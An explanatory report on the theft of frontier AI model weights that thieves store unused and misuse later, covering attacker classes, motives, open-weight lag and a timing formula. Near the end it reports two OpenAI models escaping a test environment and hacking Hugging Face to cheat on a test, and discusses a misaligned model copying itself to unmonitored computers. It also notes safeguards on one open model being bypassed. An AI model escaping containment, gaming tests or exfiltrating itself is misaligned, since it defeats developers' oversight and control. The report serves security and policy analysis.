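# Stolen AI model weights that are kept hidden and misused later

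## What is stolen, and what it means for a copy to lie dormant

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) are among the most valuable files an AI company owns. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies them can keep the copy on a drive for months or years, out of the developer's reach, until they find a use for it. Delayed misuse, meaning harmful use that begins well after the theft, is difficult for defenders because they can observe almost nothing while the copy lies dormant.

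### Numbers in a file

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. The expense is in training, which takes chips, data and researchers' time. The finished weights are a set of files. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

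Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint, so they rarely have only one version to guard. A thief might get the version that customers use, a newer one that nobody outside the company has seen, or an early one from before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

In a letter to AI companies that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published in April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote that taking weights is less like stealing a blueprint and more like stealing a finished product. They are right that the thief has little work left to do. But copying weights, unlike taking a machine from a factory, leaves nothing missing for the owner to notice. The developer still has every file and goes on serving the same customers from them.

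The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. When a company finds a flaw in a model that it runs on its own servers, it swaps in a corrected version and every user has the correction the same day. A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. The weights are plain numbers with no built-in link to the company, so the company cannot send the copy a fix or shut it off. (The exception is encrypted weights stolen without their key, which the thief cannot run.) Even if the thief is caught and a drive is recovered, there may be another copy on a second drive.

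### Which safeguards travel with the copy

Most safeguards against the misuse of a closed model are outside the model itself. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer knows something about each account. Separate software screens requests and answers, staff look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and the developer can ban anyone it catches misusing the model. For example, CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

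All of that stays with the developer. A thief who runs a copy on his own machines has no account for the developer to close, and the developer has no record of what he asks it.

A stolen copy keeps one safeguard, its training to decline certain requests, because the effects of that training are in the weights. A freshly stolen model would therefore still refuse a good deal. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further, which can weaken those refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on models with freely available weights are "effectively meaningless". That goes a bit far, and one interview is weak evidence for it. Changing a large model takes some skill and computing power, and a clumsy attempt can damage the abilities that made the model worth stealing. Still, trained-in refusals seem much more likely to delay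 misuse than to prevent it.

The defender's position gets worse the longer a stolen copy is kept. When someone tries to get around a hosted model's refusals, the developer logs every attempt and may close the account. Someone with a private copy can try as often as he likes without the developer seeing. The developer also keeps strengthening its hosted model, but the copy's refusals stay as they were when it was stolen, even if other people find better ways to weaken them.

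### From entry to use

A theft of weights has five stages. They can overlap, and an insider with legitimate access more or less skips the first.

| Stage | What happens | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An intruder gets into the developer's systems | The developer, from login and access records |
| Copying | The weights leave those systems without permission (exfiltration) | The developer, from file and network records |
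| Storage | The copy sits unused | Almost nobody outside the thief's circle |
| Preparation | The holder finds hardware, tests the model, perhaps trains it further | Chip sellers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies |
| Use | The holder, or a buyer, puts the model to work | Victims, investigators, the services where its output turns up |

A developer has its best chance of catching a theft during entry and copying, because both happen on its own systems. However, those systems may record the activity without raising an alert. In October 2026 an attacker misused credentials belonging to Fireworks AI, a company that runs open AI models for other businesses, to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for its supplier. The security engineer Marc David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Uber's alerts never fired. Uber heard about the intrusion from the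 supplier two days later. Misuse of a valid credential is hard to distinguish from ordinary work when it roughly matches the credential's normal use. Frontier weights are far larger than a set of licence records, so their transfer should be easier to spot, but only if someone has set up monitoring for it.

Once the stolen copy is in storage, it stops leaving traces. A disconnected drive draws no power and makes no network connections, and the developer's logs cover only the developer's own systems. A stored copy is rarely discovered, and when it is, the reason is usually that an accomplice talks, the holder tries to sell it, or police seize the drive while looking for something else.

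Security teams often measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Dormancy is a different period, which starts when the copying ends and continues even after the company has found and removed the intruder. If the copy lies unused for two years and the company keeps its network records for one, the evidence of how the weights left will be gone before anyone has a reason to look for it.

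Preparing and using the stolen model leaves traces again, but people other than the developer hold them. Running a frontier model at any useful scale takes a lot of specialised hardware. Those who sell or rent out that hardware may notice something odd without knowing about the theft, while the developer may know about the theft but be unable to see how the hardware is being used.

### Copies, footholds and their look-alikes

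A dormant copy is a stolen set of weights that someone stores outside the developer's control and does not run. A dormant foothold is an intruder's hidden, unused way back into the developer's systems. The two leave the developer in very different positions, though they are easy to confuse because both can go unnoticed for a long time.

Suppose an intruder gets into a developer's network in January with a contractor's password, leaves herself a hidden way back in, and does nothing with it until June. During those five months she has access but no copy of the weights, and the developer could end the threat by finding and closing the hidden entrance, or even by accident, by replacing the machine it is on. In June she returns and copies a checkpoint. In July the security team finds the entrance, closes it, resets every password and rebuilds the affected servers. The clean-up succeeds by the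 usual standards of incident response and prevents her from coming back for the better model that the developer finishes in August, but it doesn't affect the copy she already has.

A similar sequence of events occurred in October 2026 at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, but the attacker stole customer data rather than weights. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy records of coding sessions. Some of those records contained login credentials, which gave access to further internal tools. On 29 October the attacker placed a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours, and the extension tried to install a lasting backdoor. Cursor deactivated the key, revoked the credentials and removed the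 extension. These steps addressed the attacker's access but had no effect on the records already copied.

Much of what politicians and companies call the theft of AI models is actually distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes this as using an older "teacher" model to train a newer "student" that replicates the teacher's capabilities, often at much lower cost. The would-be rival asks the teacher many questions and trains the student on the answers. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

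Distillation trains a new model, the student, with its own weights, rather than copying the original's. The student's makers have to pay for that training. The developer can also see distillation happening, at least in principle, because the questions reach its model through the same service that other users use. OpenAI's allegations about Moonshot are an example. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one prompting technique on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 users, and had disabled the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or breached a database, and it was unsure whether all the people involved belonged to one group. OpenAI could count the requests and cut them off within days, but a developer cannot do either with requests to a stolen copy of its weights.

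"Model theft" can mean either taking a model's weights or copying its capabilities through its answers. For example, The Straits Times describes a bill titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which targets "query-and-copy techniques". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Capabilities can be extracted through a model's answers, so this finding does not establish that anyone took weights.

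Criminals also steal access to models, which security researchers call LLMjacking. They take a company's credentials for a hosted model, resell the access, and leave the company with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google researchers who reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. The organisations could cut it off because the thieves never had a copy of the model.

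An openly released model is the closest comparison to a dormant stolen copy. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and can then no more recall or patch them than the victim of a theft could. But a developer that releases weights chooses to do so and can test the model beforehand with that in mind, and defenders can download the same files and study them. When a closed model is stolen, the developer has made no such choice, and the holder has weights that others lack, and they may not know he has them. Open release also gives some idea of how hard it is to track weights once they are out. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Most of these users have no reason to hide their copies.

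### The public record so far

At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. He wrote that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile group without a state behind it could endanger humanity. Alexandra Alper of Reuters, who broke the story, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation but that few thefts of weights have come to light. Her report does not say which thefts she meant. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none of them appears to have published a reply to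 Khanna by late November.

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then is the Fireworks breach. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it revised this to say that the October intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the last item as incomplete model weights. Either phrase could mean some of a model's files, which would probably not run on their own, or a checkpoint from unfinished training, which might run. It is also unclear whether the attacker took a copy of the weights or only had access to them.

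Fireworks' business is hosting open models, so the weights were more likely customers' adapted versions of those models than a frontier developer's, and no published account says that a frontier developer's weights were involved. David adds that Fireworks links the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to models. Such a group has little obvious reason to store weights for years. The episode does show how long the facts can take to come out. Weights were first mentioned about a month after the intrusion was discovered, even though the company knew it had been broken into and had hired outside investigators.

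As of late November 2026, no public account describes anyone misusing stolen frontier weights long after taking them. This is weak reassurance, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the theft or recognises the model in use and then reports it, and an unused copy gives outsiders little chance to do either. There is also no public evidence that any such copy exists. Without known cases, the likelihood of delayed misuse has to be judged from who could steal frontier weights and what they would gain by waiting to use them.

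## Who might take the weights and hold them back

A threat model describes who might attack and what they could do. For delayed misuse, it needs to cover what each actor wants, whether it can obtain the weights, whether it can run them, and what would make it wait. An actor that can steal a model but has no way to run it may store the copy until it can, or sell it, while one with a data centre ready may have no reason to wait.

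Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that AI companies' assumptions about attackers are routinely implicit or inconsistent. The paper proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the relevant field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang was writing about openly released models, but the list also suits stolen ones. Time horizon matters most for copies kept hidden for later use, and the best-known classification of weight thieves covers it only partly.

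### Who could obtain the weights

That classification comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the research organisation RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, which in brief are:

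| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who typically works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
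| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and keeps OC5 for its few most important targets. An insider is in OC3 despite having far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, because he starts with access and because defending against either costs roughly the same. The "time" column gives the length of the operation, not how long an attacker would be willing to keep the stolen weights unused.

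RAND then counted the routes by which any of these attackers might reach the weights, and found 38 distinct attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attack vectors
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
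- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

RAND's count of 38 attack vectors includes distillation, so it covers slightly more than the copying of files. RAND found evidence that the vast majority of the 38 have been used in the real world. Protecting against one category of attack does little against the others, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a supplier or a bribed employee.

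The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are for a target with the security of an average technology company, so they are a poor guide to an attacker's chances against a well-defended AI laboratory. They are also less reliable for the most capable attackers, about whom the experts disagreed more.

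Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop any state, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejects both views, because known breaches show that standard practice doesn't stop every state, and because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

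The public record is least complete for the attackers who matter most. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

### Who could run them

Far fewer actors could use a stolen model well than could, with luck, steal one. According to RAND, using the weights also requires computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to get than the computing power because it is a small amount of information, many employees need to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights. Design information has leaked before. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes how hackers broke into OpenAI's internal messaging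 and took details about the design of its technology, though apparently no algorithms or training data.

RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and Nevo called it negligible next to the cost of training. That is true of the price per answer, but it probably understates the difficulty for a thief. A low price per answer depends on expensive machines that someone keeps busy, and the thief has to get hold of such machines before he can produce the first one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the resources and expertise needed to run and adapt the largest open-weight models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. A stolen frontier model would be at least as demanding. (A later section works out how much memory and how many chips it needs.)

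Actors who lack the hardware to run stolen weights may also steal computing power. In LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, Google's chief threat analyst John Hultquist describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. One was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. But the account doesn't give the size of the models, and a large frontier model would be much harder to run unnoticed on someone else's servers than a small one.

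### What a thief would gain

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* discusses the possible rewards of theft. The post is short, and he describes it as hastily written, but it is useful because it gives as much space to why a theft might disappoint the thief as to why it might be worthwhile.

Banerjee doesn't expect a thief to make money by selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. It might do better with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, but OpenAI could release that model and undercut the thief. Banerjee also expects little research insight from the weights alone, because they reveal the architecture but not much about how the developer trained the model. An exception is a model trained on the company's internal documents, which might repeat trade secrets when asked. A commenter on the post doubts that current frontier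 models know much about their own training. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

Misuse without safeguards is a stronger motive. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. A private copy gives someone with such plans unrestricted use of the model, which they can't easily buy.

Resale is less certain. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but doubts they are worth that much if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. The weak commercial and research value he described earlier would also lower the price.

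Zhang sees decent value in early access to an unreleased model if the model speeds up AI research. For example, a country that was behind could steal a future model that makes its developer's research five times faster, use it in its own laboratories and catch up. Zhang notes that Anthropic has already kept one model, Mythos, from public release because of its hacking abilities. But the advantage of early access shrinks with every month the copy goes unused, so a rational thief with this motive would use the model at once. If the thief did so quietly, the developer would see nothing, just as it would if the copy were dormant.

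Banerjee's reasons not to steal include the diplomatic consequences of being caught with an American company's model and the possibility that attackers have only "one chance", because the developer would tighten its security after a theft. (He suspects that they would have many.) If the worry about tighter security is right, an intruder has a reason to keep his access hidden and delay the theft until the developer finishes a model worth stealing. He also has a reason to keep the theft secret afterwards, since any use that reveals it could prevent him from stealing the next model.

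### Years of advantage, or months

How long a thief can wait before using a stolen model depends on how fast it loses its value. When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete, Nevo said it depends on the purpose. In competition between countries, the model's age matters, though a theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". He thought age hardly mattered for catastrophic misuse, because if someone can do something terrible with a model, it doesn't help that the developer has a better one a few months later. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage.

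The opposing view is based on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, repeated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed models. On that estimate, after a thief has stored a copy for a year, anyone may be able to download an equally good model.

Both can be right, because they compare stealing the weights with different alternatives. Theft could plausibly save years for a country that would otherwise have to build an equivalent model itself. But if the country could download a rival's equivalent open model a year later, theft gains it only about a year. At the current lag, "years of advantage" therefore looks too high for most thieves, unless the leading developers pull further ahead or open releases stop.

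Nevo's point about catastrophic misuse is more convincing. The stolen copy remains as dangerous as it was, although the theft adds little to the overall danger once an open model can do the same things. A developer should worry most about abilities that open models are slow to match or that their makers deliberately leave out.

### Which actors would wait

**States** have both the ability to steal weights and the patience to hold them back. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* names theft and sabotage as China's motives for going after American companies' internal models. Chinese companies can extract capabilities from released models by distillation instead of stealing the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies said in September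 that six China-based firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer has not put into service, so unreleased weights look like the better target for theft.

There is a precedent for a state holding more access than it uses. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers put backdoors into 18,000 organisations through a software update. Nevo told Rodriguez that they installed further malware in just over 200 of these, chosen by hand, and had about 14 months of undetected access. They never used the great majority of the backdoors. This is evidence that a state can be patient with access, but it doesn't establish that one would leave a working model unused. A state with chips and an AI programme would have good reasons to run the model privately. Weaker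 states are perhaps more likely to store a copy, because they might obtain one before they have the hardware to run it.

**Criminal groups** want money, and for now they can get most of what a frontier model offers without stealing one. LB.ua reports that underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and that some sellers promise free replacements if the developer bans an account. A gang that obtained weights would probably try to sell them or extort the developer while the model was new. It would have reason to store them for a long time mainly if it couldn't find a buyer or the police were too close.

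**Terrorist groups** may have the strongest reason to want a model without safeguards and the least ability to run one. RAND includes the well-resourced ones in OC3, so it does not rule out theft by them. Nevo points out that within a month of GPT-4's release someone had published ChaosGPT, an automated agent with instructions to destroy humanity. It made no progress and may well have been a stunt, but it shows that someone is willing to give a model such instructions. A serious group would need more than the model. It might leave its copy unused while it waited for hardware, materials or a specialist. That delay would be involuntary and could end quickly once the group had what it needed.

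**Insiders** worried nearly all of RAND's experts. Nevo illustrates why with a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of at least one leak. The 98% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes the employees are independent of one another, but small doubts add up quickly across a large staff whatever the exact figure.

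An employee who steals the weights also has reasons to leave them unused. He usually can't run a frontier model at home, and using or selling the copy while he still works for the company would expose him. He might keep it as insurance against dismissal, as something to offer a future employer, or because someone is bribing or threatening him and has not yet told him what to do with it.

**Ideological leakers** need no hardware, since they only have to upload the files. Two models have leaked in roughly this way. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when the company was giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers anonymously posted Miqu, a model that Mistral had shared quite freely with clients. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.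 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, which is consistent with RAND's count if passing on files that a company gave you is a leak and not a theft. Neither company was guarding its model closely, so neither case is much evidence about a leaker inside a frontier laboratory. Someone who believes that the public should have a model has little reason to hold it for years, though he might wait until he has left the company or until a political dispute over access gives the leak more effect.

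**Buyers** matter because one party can steal the weights and another can run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't exploit a stolen research insight may sell it to a better-resourced actor. The same reasoning applies to weights, perhaps more easily, because the buyer doesn't have to train a model. Defenders therefore can't rule out an actor as a user of stolen weights just because it could never break in.

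**An AI system** might itself be the thief. Banerjee includes the case of a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, that copies itself to computers nobody monitors so that it can act freely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes the closest public event, in which two OpenAI models left a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The event shows that models can get out of an environment meant to hold them, but it isn't evidence that they aim to survive outside the company. Delay would also work differently for an AI thief, because weights that nobody is running cannot plan or decide anything. A person, or another system already running, would have to start a dormant copy.

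The table below compares these judgements. Entries marked "E" rest on documented events, and those marked "J" rest on judgement, including expert judgement. Every entry in the last two columns is a J because there is no public case of someone keeping a stolen frontier model and using it later. The last column lists events that people outside the actor's circle could observe.

| Actor | Motive | Means to run the model | Likely reason for delay | Observable event that would end the delay |
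|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | Commercial and intelligence advantage (E); faster AI research (J) | Own data centres (J) | Keeping the theft secret; saving the model for a crisis (J) | Military conflict, or loss of access to foreign models (J) |
| Other states | Weapons work, surveillance (J) | Limited; may have to rent or import (J) | Shortage of chips and skilled staff (J) | A large chip purchase or a new data centre (J) |
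| Criminal groups | Money (E) | Hijacked cloud servers (E), probably too few for a frontier model (J) | No buyer yet; police attention (J) | An offer for sale or an extortion demand (J) |
| Terrorist groups | Mass harm (J) | Very little (J) | Missing hardware, materials or expertise (J) | Recruitment of specialists, or an attempt to rent large amounts of computing power (J) |
| Insiders | Money, grievance or coercion (J) | Very little alone (J) | Still employed; fear of being traced (J) | Resignation or dismissal; a move to a rival (J) |
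| Ideological leakers | Making the model public (J) | None needed; uploading the files is enough (E) | Waiting for a safer or more effective moment (J) | A public dispute over access to the model (J) |
| Buyers | A capability they cannot build or rent (J) | Varies; greatest for states (J) | Testing the copy and preparing hardware (J) | Purchase or rental of suitable hardware (J) |
| An AI system that copies itself | Freedom from its developer's control (J) | Computers that nobody monitors (J) | Nobody has started the copy (J) | Unexplained use of computing power (J) |

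## When a thief gains by waiting

Some holders of a stolen model wait because they lack the chips, the staff or a buyer. Others could use it now but choose to wait, which makes sense only if they expect to gain more from it later. A stolen model usually loses value over time, so the gain from waiting has to be large enough to outweigh that loss.

### How soon anyone can download an equal

How fast a stolen model loses value depends mainly on the open-weight lag, the time it takes for a freely downloadable model to match a closed model's capability. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag at three to seven months, shorter than the six months to a year that Zhang used.

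Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher rather than tie statistically. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this measure the lag has grown slightly.

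*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison on 3 December with a different index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights were published on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, and this shorter gap is more useful for judging a theft. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and kept it unused would have lost their general advantage in about nine weeks. Other major open models since 2024 were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind when they came out.

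The true gap is probably wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people running private benchmarks often access open models through outside hosting companies, and that technical faults at those companies may make the models look worse than they are.

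Epoch's other reason, that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, matters more for theft. A comparison of public models leaves out the time before release, so a thief who takes a model three months before its release has those three months as well as the lag. For an unreleased model, six months to a year is therefore still a reasonable guess for how long it will take before anyone can download its equal.

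### The lag in hacking ability

A general index may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking separately and found it was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of AISI test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better for ranking models than for predicting success against a guarded company. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached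 similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking and, overall, with GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. At first, open models seemed not to repeat it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). But in mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it thought the model was so capable.

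Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so its assessment is not neutral. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. By either account, a thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had rare capabilities for well under a year.

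By September he would also have lost some of his targets, though his copy would have been as capable as it was in April. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each one that a software maker fixes is one fewer for the thief to exploit, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

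### What can make an old copy more useful

A thief who holds stolen weights benefits as computing gets cheaper. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla estimate that output of GPT-4's quality cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 itself in 2023 would have benefited from only part of that 50-fold fall, because much of it comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. Downloading one of those models would now serve the thief better than running the stolen copy.

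Computing may not keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A thief who waits for rented chips to become affordable could find them scarcer instead.

Better software and further training can also make an old model more capable. AISI says its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The holder of a stolen copy could likewise get more out of it by giving it better tools for planning and checking long tasks, or by training it further for one narrow job. Stolen weights might therefore do more harm after months in storage than they could have done when new.

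Anyone with an open model can make the same improvements, though, usually with help from other people, so they make the stolen copy more capable without adding much to the holder's advantage. New hardware makes the most difference to a holder who could not run his copy before, but even he has to compare that copy with the models he could download by then. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Someone who eventually acquires enough chips to run an old stolen model of that size can run a newer open one instead.

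### Hacking, biology and AI research

How much value a stolen model loses during a year in storage depends on what the thief wants it for. It loses the most if he wants it for AI research, where it is valuable only because it is ahead of other laboratories' models.

Some of a stolen model's value for hacking lasts longer. Defenders fix particular flaws, but a capable model can look for new ones, and many organisations are slow to install updates. However, defenders can use newer models to search the same software first. A copy that was ahead of every defender when stolen could be behind most of them a year later but still good enough to attack a small company or a neglected server.

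Nevo's point that a model's age hardly matters for catastrophic misuse applies best to biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. People can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched, because new vaccines and better detection take years to reach most of them.

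But open models may soon offer the same help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). This is only one evaluation, and there is much less evidence about how far open models lag in biology than in hacking. If it is right, a thief with biological aims would not have exclusive access to such help for long.

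### A formula for when to strike

Governments that collect unknown software flaws face a similar choice. They can use a flaw now and risk its discovery, or save it for a crisis and risk that someone fixes it first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for this decision, which applies to any resource that its holder might lose by using it or by waiting.

In each period, the owner sees how much he would gain by using the resource now. These are the stakes. He knows how often high stakes occur but not when they will next do so. He therefore picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The formula needs five quantities:

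- p, the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period
- G, the average stakes when they do
- S, or stealth, the chance that a resource used now will still be useful in the next period
- P, or persistence, the chance that a resource left unused now will still be useful in the next period
- w, the discount factor, which is how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now

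The value of the resource, V, is then:

V = p[G + wSV] + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers periods in which the owner acts. He collects G and has a chance S of keeping a resource worth V, discounted by w. The second part covers periods in which he holds back, collects nothing and has a better chance, P, of keeping the resource. Collecting the terms in V gives:

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by calculating V for several and choosing the highest. There is also a direct route. If the stakes today are s, acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV. Acting is at least as good when s + wSV ≥ wPV, or

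s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the resource. P − S is the extra chance of losing the resource because of its use, and wV is what the owner loses if that happens. If use adds nothing to the risk, the expected loss is zero and there is no reason to wait, however valuable the resource might be in a future crisis.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die, where the stakes in each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With w = 0.9 and persistence P = 0.8, an owner with stealth S = 0.1 does best to wait for at least a 3, while an owner with S = 0.8 should act on any roll. Changing the stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 raises the best threshold, because the rare high roll is now worth more. Waiting therefore makes sense when stealth is low, persistence is high and a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

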